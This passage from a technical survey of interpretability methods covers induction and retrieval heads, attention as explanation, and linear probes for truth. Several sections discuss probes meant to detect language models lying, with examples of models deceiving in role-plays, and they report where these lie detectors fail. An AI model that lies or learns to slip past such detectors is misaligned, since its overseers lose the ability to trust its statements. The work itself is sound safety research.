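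Later studies often score prefix matching alone. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) show each model 50 random tokens twice. At each token of the second copy, they record how much attention each head gives to the token that came next in the first copy. They average these weights over 1,000 sequences and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1, then call the top 2% of heads induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) use a similar score with four copies. About 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98.

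These scores identify heads that continue repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues made the much broader proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither the abrupt increase nor induction heads until Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include the previous token.

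Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence for those models as correlational.

Crosbie and Shutova ran ablations on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to label four-letter sequences by whether they repeated a pair of letters. It was right 91.3% of the time. Replacing the outputs of the top 3% of induction heads with their averages reduced accuracy to 51.5%, about the level of guessing, compared with 79.7% when they did the same to random heads from the same layers. When they kept the induction heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones, accuracy was 58.7%. This suggests that most of the heads' effect on accuracy depended on the attention links behind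 the score.

Yin and Steinhardt reached a different conclusion after studying 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with worked examples, such as pairs of words and their antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the examples and replaced the head's output with that average. A head scored higher the more this raised the probability of the right answer.

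The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads barely overlap, but the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top heads of one kind score at around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. But when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random removals. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply.

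Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for Olsson's measure, the difference between early and late tokens. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy on tasks with worked examples. Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate the two kinds of head, so some of the effect they found may come from heads that do both. Their letter task also relies more directly on pattern matching than most of Yin and Steinhardt's language tasks do. Neither result settles which kind of head matters more in Llama-3-8B, which Yin and Steinhardt didn't test.

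Two studies from 2025 manipulated the score during training. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short sequences of repeated random tokens. The added sequences increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with worked examples. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer caused the largest relative drop in performance in models trained only on ordinary text, even though these models had less induction activity. Sabry and Belz think the added sequences produced redundant heads, each of which matters less.

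The score can also miss the function it is supposed to detect. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), researchers penalised models during training for attending in the prefix-matching pattern. The scores fell, but some models still learned to repeat random sequences, one of them by reading the information from neighbouring positions.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch facts from long documents. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. A head gets credit for a needle token if, when the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of needle tokens it gets credit for, so a head credited with nine tokens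 of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called any head that scored above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, about 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned models had nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models.

The score uses only the attention pattern and the output, so a head could score highly without affecting the answer. Wu and colleagues checked for this with ablation, which means disabling heads and measuring the effect. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while disabling random heads did much less harm. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question.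 It made little difference when the model answered at once from what it had learned in training.

Retrieval heads also appear in newer models. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, only a small subset of heads retrieve strongly, mostly in the later layers. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) compared the top 5% of heads before and after further training. Of the 58 top text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which also handles images, 46 were already top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, the figure was 34 of 39. The set is less stable across text lengths, as only 71% of the text-retrieval heads found at 8,000 tokens were still in the top group at 128,000.

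The threshold needs adjusting from model to model. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B but used 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3. They generated answers from each model with and without its retrieval heads, then trained the model to prefer the answers from the intact version. On a benchmark of long-document tasks at 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1's score from 46.4 to 48.7. The score rose only to 47.2 when they disabled the same number of other heads to generate the worse answers, so the choice of heads mattered. For Qwen3 at that length, disabling random heads worked slightly better than disabling retrieval heads (45.9 against 45.6), although retrieval heads had the advantage on shorter texts. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker effect in Qwen3 to its retrieval being spread over more heads.

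A fixed list also hides how the set of retrieval heads changes from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the criterion separately to each generated token in five models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the criterion at any one token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. Disabling the heads that met it at each token nearly abolished retrieval, and did far more damage than disabling an equal number from the top of the fixed list.

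Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that a longer fixed list would include most of the active heads, although the researchers conclude that it would miss most of them. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads the two sets share by the number in either set. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, this can't exceed about 0.13, and they found 0.124. On average, then, about 12 of the 13 active heads were on the list. The active heads change from token to token, but mostly within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. The ablation also favours the token-by-token set, because the researchers chose that set after seeing which token the model was about to write.

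### Attention weights as explanations

An older, simpler practice is to read only the attention weights and take the most heavily weighted words as the reason for a model's answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the dispute over this practice to 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design, with an added attention layer. They kept each trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that would give almost the same prediction. They often found such weights, and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the explanation for the prediction.

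Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that someone inserts afterwards are not ones the network would have produced. They therefore trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They then transferred both the original and the alternative attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more, which suggests that they had captured something about the task.

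The two results are compatible. If two words have identical value vectors, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same output as 0.1 and 0.9, but someone reading the weights would name a different word as the reason in each case. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights contain useful information, which is a weaker claim than saying the top-weighted word caused a particular answer. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe how the model reached its output.

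A further difficulty in transformers is that, by the later layers, the vector at each position also holds information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head, which continues the sequence "A B ... A" with B. Its attention pattern correctly shows that it copies B, but not that it found B through the A before it.

A head can also attend very selectively without mattering much to the output. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables rather than words. They examined one kind of attention head, of which the model has three in each of its 18 layers. They measured selectivity by the entropy of the attention weights, scaled from 0 (all the weight in one place) to 1 (evenly spread). On a task where the target was *a* × *b* + *c*, two heads in the first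 layer both scored 0.22. Ablating one changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head they examined, while ablating the other had almost no effect. The two heads may have attended to different columns, which entropy would not show because it measures only how concentrated the attention is. Another head may also have compensated when the second one was ablated.

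## Training a linear probe to separate true from false statements

With a linear probe, researchers first choose a property, such as whether a statement is true, and then look for a direction in the activations that tracks it. The logit lens and direct logit attribution, by contrast, can find only what corresponds to tokens in the vocabulary.

### Collecting the activations

Training a probe first requires a set of statements labeled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one from 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, they filled in a template from a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false statements by taking the value from another row, which might change the 1 to 34. Because true and false statements share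 a template, a probe can't rely much on differences in style to separate them.

Researchers then run the model on each statement and record the residual stream vector at one layer, often at the last token position, because earlier positions contain nothing about the words that follow them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also try averaging the probe's scores over many tokens and learning how much weight each token should get. Researchers also have to leave out tokens that reveal the label. To train a deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio put the same unfinished fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and use activations only from the fact.

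The best layer varies between models, so Bajwa and Poesio choose it by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting probes on part of the training data and comparing their AUROC on the rest. Choosing the layer by its score on the test statements would make the result look better than it is. Before fitting, researchers usually centre the activations by subtracting their average, and often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few coordinates with very large values don't dominate. Finally, they use the probe to score statements that played no part in the training.

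### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression turns an activation vector h into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of −log p over true statements and −log(1 − p) over false ones. The objective usually includes a penalty on the length of w to keep the weights small. The fitted w is the truth direction.

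The other method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

The score of a new statement is again w · h.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose each statement's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second measures how famous the subject is. The training set has two true statements, at (1, 6) and (1, −2), and two false ones, at (−1, 2) and (−1, −6). The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the difference of means is (2, 4), which gives more weight to fame than to truth. Taking the dot product of each statement's vector with (2, 4) gives scores of 26 and −6 for the true statements and 6 and −26 for the false ones. A threshold of zero therefore misclassifies one true statement and one false one.

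After enough training, logistic regression puts nearly all its weight on the first number. With w = (3, 0) and b = 0, it gives both true statements a 95% probability of being true and both false ones 5%.

Pairing each true statement in the data with a false one about the same subject would also have solved the problem. The false statements would then be at (−1, 6) and (−1, −2), and the difference of means would be (2, 0), because both groups would have the same average fame.

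Logistic regression overfits easily. When each vector has 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,000 statements, some linear boundary will normally fit any set of labels, even random ones, so accuracy on the training statements means very little.

### An early result with labels

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each topic. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could use patterns that a linear probe would miss. On average it labelled 71% of statements correctly from the activations of OPT-6.7B and 83% from those of Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are for whichever of five layers scored best on the test topics, and the worst layers gave 64% for OPT and 71% for Llama 2.

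The same kind of classifier trained on BERT's sentence vectors reached only 54%, so the wording of the statements gave little indication of whether they were true. Prompting OPT-6.7B to classify the statements, with a few labelled examples, also gave 54%. The model's activations therefore held information that its answers did not reflect, although a better prompt might have drawn out more of it.

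Results were weaker on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written itself. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, while the AUROC was as high as 0.76. The classifier labeled about 70% of the statements true when only about half were. Using 30% of these statements to set the threshold raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%.

### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe's good score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than how the model organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by also training probes on a meaningless control task. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be number 12. A probe can learn these tags only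 by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

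Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested it was selective. The random tags depend on the word, which the activations encode, so the score partly measures how easily the word can be identified from the activations.

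For truth, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle the labels. When Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on shuffled labels, it reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. Testing on a held-out topic is a stronger safeguard against memorisation, since memorising statements about cities doesn't help the classifier judge statements about animals.

A more useful control tests whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position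 and success but broke any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes outperformed their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same control could be applied to a truth probe by shuffling labels within each topic.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe that needs labels can be trained only on statements that people can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this limit with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

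CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the ending itself no longer separates them. A probe with the same formula as logistic regression then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

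[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS separates statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so a reported score can't fall below 50%.

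Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Only UnifiedQA was much affected. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

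This looks like knowledge that the model has but doesn't express, but two details weaken the case. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unusual, not because it contained wrong answers. CCS also kept its accuracy only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

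The loss mattered less than the pairs. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most. This method did not use consistency but still reached 70.1% accuracy.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the loss does not distinguish truth from any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find such a probe.

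Their experiments showed that this can happen in practice. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, whether a film review was positive. Unsupervised probes then classified the reviews no better than chance. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

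A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her answer for companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

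Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not represent Alice's opinion itself. In the film review experiment, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the right answer was still decodable, but the unsupervised methods had picked out something more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this to CCS's assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent difference left once centring has removed the effect of the "Yes" or "No" ending.

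### What the label may stand for

Labels prevent a probe from learning to detect "Banana" instead of truth, but it may still detect another property that coincides with truth. To label statements reliably, researchers have to use uncontroversial facts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that many other properties coincide with truth on such facts, including being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. A probe for common opinion would therefore score just as well as a probe for truth. The two would give different answers on a popular misconception, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but the test set would have to include such misconceptions to reveal the difference.

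The probe might also pick up how likely the text is. Azaria and Mitchell compared their classifier with the probability that OPT-6.7B gave to whole sentences. The model gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates" (about 5 in 10 million versus 3 in 100 billion), partly because the first sentence is shorter. The classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%. The classifier therefore can't have relied on likelihood alone, although this comparison covered fewer than 20 sentences.

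A model's beliefs can also differ from the facts. If the model believes a false statement, a probe for belief should classify that statement as true, but it would be marked wrong under labels based on the facts. Some datasets therefore base their labels on the model's own answers. In the lie-detection data used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is a lie if the model answers incorrectly when instructed to deceive but correctly without that instruction.

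It may be unclear whose belief a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model trained on internet text to keep track of what many kinds of people believe, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when comparing right and wrong answers from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, likewise concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

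### Conditions for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a pattern of activation should meet to count as a belief. A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise it could not help to explain why the model does well.
- **Coherence:** a statement and its negation should get opposite values, paraphrases should get the same one, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
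- **Uniformity:** one decoding method should work across subjects. If the direction for "true" were reversed between geography and arithmetic, a probe trained on one would be wrong about the other.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the pattern, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Azaria and Mitchell selected their classifier for accuracy alone, while Burns and colleagues selected theirs for coherence. Both methods did badly when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements. Testing on a held-out topic or a new dataset gives some evidence that a probe works consistently across subjects, but neither original study intervened on the model, so neither tested whether the model uses what the probe detects.

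Use is also the hardest condition to test, because the expected effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is doing. An honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief to give opposite answers. Grammatical number is easier to test, since changing a model's representation of a noun from singular to plural should change the verb from "is" to "are". For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether the change makes the model perform worse. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity should make it recommend something less suitable.

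Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking the truth could help a language model predict text well. They are replying to critics who hold that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. In their view, this objection confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it.

### Why a truth direction might form in training

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain one way a model could come to encode truth linearly. They propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict what comes next.

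The proposal's evidence from real text is a set of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked each event as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the proposal only indirectly, since an article can correctly report that something did not happen.

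They then built a toy version of the problem. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are right with a fixed probability, say 80%, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving the right second attribute a probability of about 80%, while a model that checks the first pair can be almost certain after a correct one and spread its probability evenly after a wrong one. With many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss by 0.72 bits per example. "True" here means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data.

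The simplest model they studied has one attention head, which attends equally to all tokens so far, followed by normalisation. Training leads to the following mechanism:

1. For a subject, the head adds the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the subject itself.
2. For an attribute, it does the opposite, adding the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracting the attribute.
3. If the pair is correct, these four pieces cancel. If it is wrong, they remain and make the vector longer.
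4. Normalisation divides by the vector's length, so everything else in the vector ends up smaller after a wrong pair.

Suppose each of the four pieces has length 1 and points in its own direction, and the rest of the vector, which includes the prediction for the second subject, also has length 1. After a correct pair, the total length is 1 and the rest keeps its size. After a wrong pair, the total length is √5, or about 2.24, and the rest shrinks to 0.45. This also shrinks the logits, making the model less confident.

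Normalisation also makes truth linearly decodable. Before normalisation, the vectors for wrong pairs surround those for correct pairs, so no flat boundary can separate the two groups. Afterwards, any component that was the same for all pairs is larger for the correct ones, so a simple threshold separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation this model has no linear separator at the first attribute. In this model, the length of the vector causes both the truth direction and the drop in confidence.

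They also trained a one-layer model without freezing its attention weights or embeddings, on data where 99% of examples were correct. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. A linear truth encoding appeared only after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model became less confident after false pairs. The encoding never appeared when all the examples were correct.

Small transformers with MLP blocks went through the same two phases when trained on English sentences about a single relation, such as where people work. However, Ravfogel and colleagues had paired these sentences so that both sentences in a pair were true or both were false. The result therefore does not show that training on ordinary text has the same effect.

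An experiment on a model trained on ordinary text used Llama 3 8B and statements about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding three times the difference between the class means at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences.

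These results fit the proposal, but a model that just imitates the kind of text it has read would also do worse after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues did not show that the cancellation happens in Llama 3 8B. They think a full-sized model is unlikely to use exactly this mechanism, and describe it as one of probably several ways a truth direction can arise.

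## Truth probes tested on statements unlike their training data

Testing a truth probe on a kind of text it wasn't trained on can expose shortcuts that an ordinary held-out test misses, because held-out statements usually come from the same templates as the training statements and contain the same coincidental patterns. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier can score perfectly on new photographs from the same collection by using only the ground, but it would then mislabel a cow on sand.

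Levinstein and Herrmann tested how well a truth probe handles negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B and tested it on scientific facts, a topic it had not been trained on. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would get nearly every negated statement wrong if it had got the original right, so it would score below 20%. The negation therefore changed some of the probe's outputs, but most of its answers on negated statements were still wrong.

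More varied training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original, affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but the new probes classified only 53% to 60% of the negations of those facts correctly.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels, did no better on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave affirmative statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, whether or not the statements were true. Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this, but these probes had a hidden layer and could probably use other differences between the two groups.

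### A second direction for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second direction in the activations. They collected statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated form, and recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. They approximated each statement's activation as

activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

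Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones it is reversed and points from true to false.

The product τp is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but its τp is −1 because "Paris is in Australia" is false. So t_G tracks whether the statement is true as written, while t_P tracks whether it would be true without the negation.

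A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate t_G from t_P, because p is always +1. Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), and ignore the topic average. True affirmative statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so the difference of means points along (1, 2). A true negated statement is at (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one scores 3, so the probe ranks negated statements the wrong way round. If t_P were (0, 1), the same length as t_G, both would score zero. If it were shorter than t_G, the ranking would be correct.

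When Bürger and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements from five topics and tested on the sixth, t_G separated true statements from false ones well in both forms. Using t_P alone gave almost 0% accuracy on the negated statements. Their full classifier, which uses t_G and adjusts its threshold for negation, reached 94% on unseen topics. Logistic regression did equally well with the same training data, so the gain on unseen topics came from including negated statements.

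The classifier outperformed logistic regression by a wider margin on unfamiliar kinds of text. On statements joined by "and" or "or", it scored 75%, compared with 70% for logistic regression. It also detected lies that Llama 3 8B told in role-plays, such as when it played an estate agent concealing termites, with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The role-play test used only 104 replies, which one researcher had sorted by hand after excluding ambiguous ones.

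Removing both directions still left true and false statements about cities separable, which suggests that other features are linked to truth within a single topic. A probe trained on one topic can rely on these features and fail on other topics.

### The same test at every layer

Bürger and colleagues looked at one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote nine tasks, six about cities and three about arithmetic, which require increasing amounts of work:

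| Task | What the model must work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
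| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: … |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

For each task and layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on final-token activations from 70% of the statements. They tested each probe on the remaining 30% and on the other tasks.

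In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain facts (F0) were nearly perfect on plain facts from layer 4 onwards. But on negated facts (F1), the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every true negated statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, the ranking reversed, and the probes separated true negated statements from false ones well. Tests on plain facts alone would have shown no difference between layer 5 and layer 20.

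Reaching an AUROC of 0 requires as much information as reaching an AUROC of 1. To see where the information came from, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance t_P and t_G explain at each layer. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. This matches the toy example, where the ranking is inverted if t_P is longer, disappears if the two are equally long and is correct if t_G is longer.

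Bürger and colleagues had chosen layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing, with two equally strong directions halfway through and a single general direction dominating later.

Poulis and colleagues say the early probes detect a surface feature, sentence polarity, but this may understate what the early layers represent. Since t_P tracks whether the core claim holds, these layers must already contain the fact that Paris is in France. They just don't seem to combine that fact with "not".

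### Asking the model to judge

These probes were trained on statements given to the model without any instruction. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For tasks F0 to F2, the truth directions found with the question were almost orthogonal to those found without it, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. In certain layers, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy on F0 and F1 when applied to activations recorded with it.

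Including the question also improved transfer in some cases. At layer 25, probes trained on single sums (A1) separated true from false statements in F0 to F2 with an average AUROC of 0.96 without the question and 1.0 with it. Probes trained on two-step sums (A2) transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly for probes trained on F3 to F5.

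In control experiments, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, so the identity of the last token does not cause the effect. Leaving out "Answer" while keeping the question gave directions close to those found without any instruction. Putting a meaningless phrase or "Read the following sentence" before the statement changed the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer in the same way. The effect probably appears only when the model is about to give a verdict.

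### Adding steps

Probes did much worse when a statement required intermediate results. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 transferred well to F1 and F2 but poorly to F4 and F5. Training on F3, a harder task, did not solve the problem. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. A model can solve F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the named country. The AUROC dropped with lists of three cities, where this no longer works, and fell little further with four or five.

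Probes could decode the truth of arithmetic statements later in the network than the truth of simple facts, and mainly for statements with a single operation. Probes trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3.

Length may also explain part of this decline, because the harder statements are longer. Another possible explanation is that the models couldn't solve the tasks, which Poulis and colleagues did not check. If a model can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) in a single pass, no probe should be able to detect from its activations whether a statement about the answer is true. The decline would then reflect the limits of the model's arithmetic and would not show how it represents truth.

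### Evidence for broader transfer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes fail on negation mostly in weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negated versions. Probes for Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, those for Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. The three linear probe types and one non-linear type they tried did about equally well on the stronger models.

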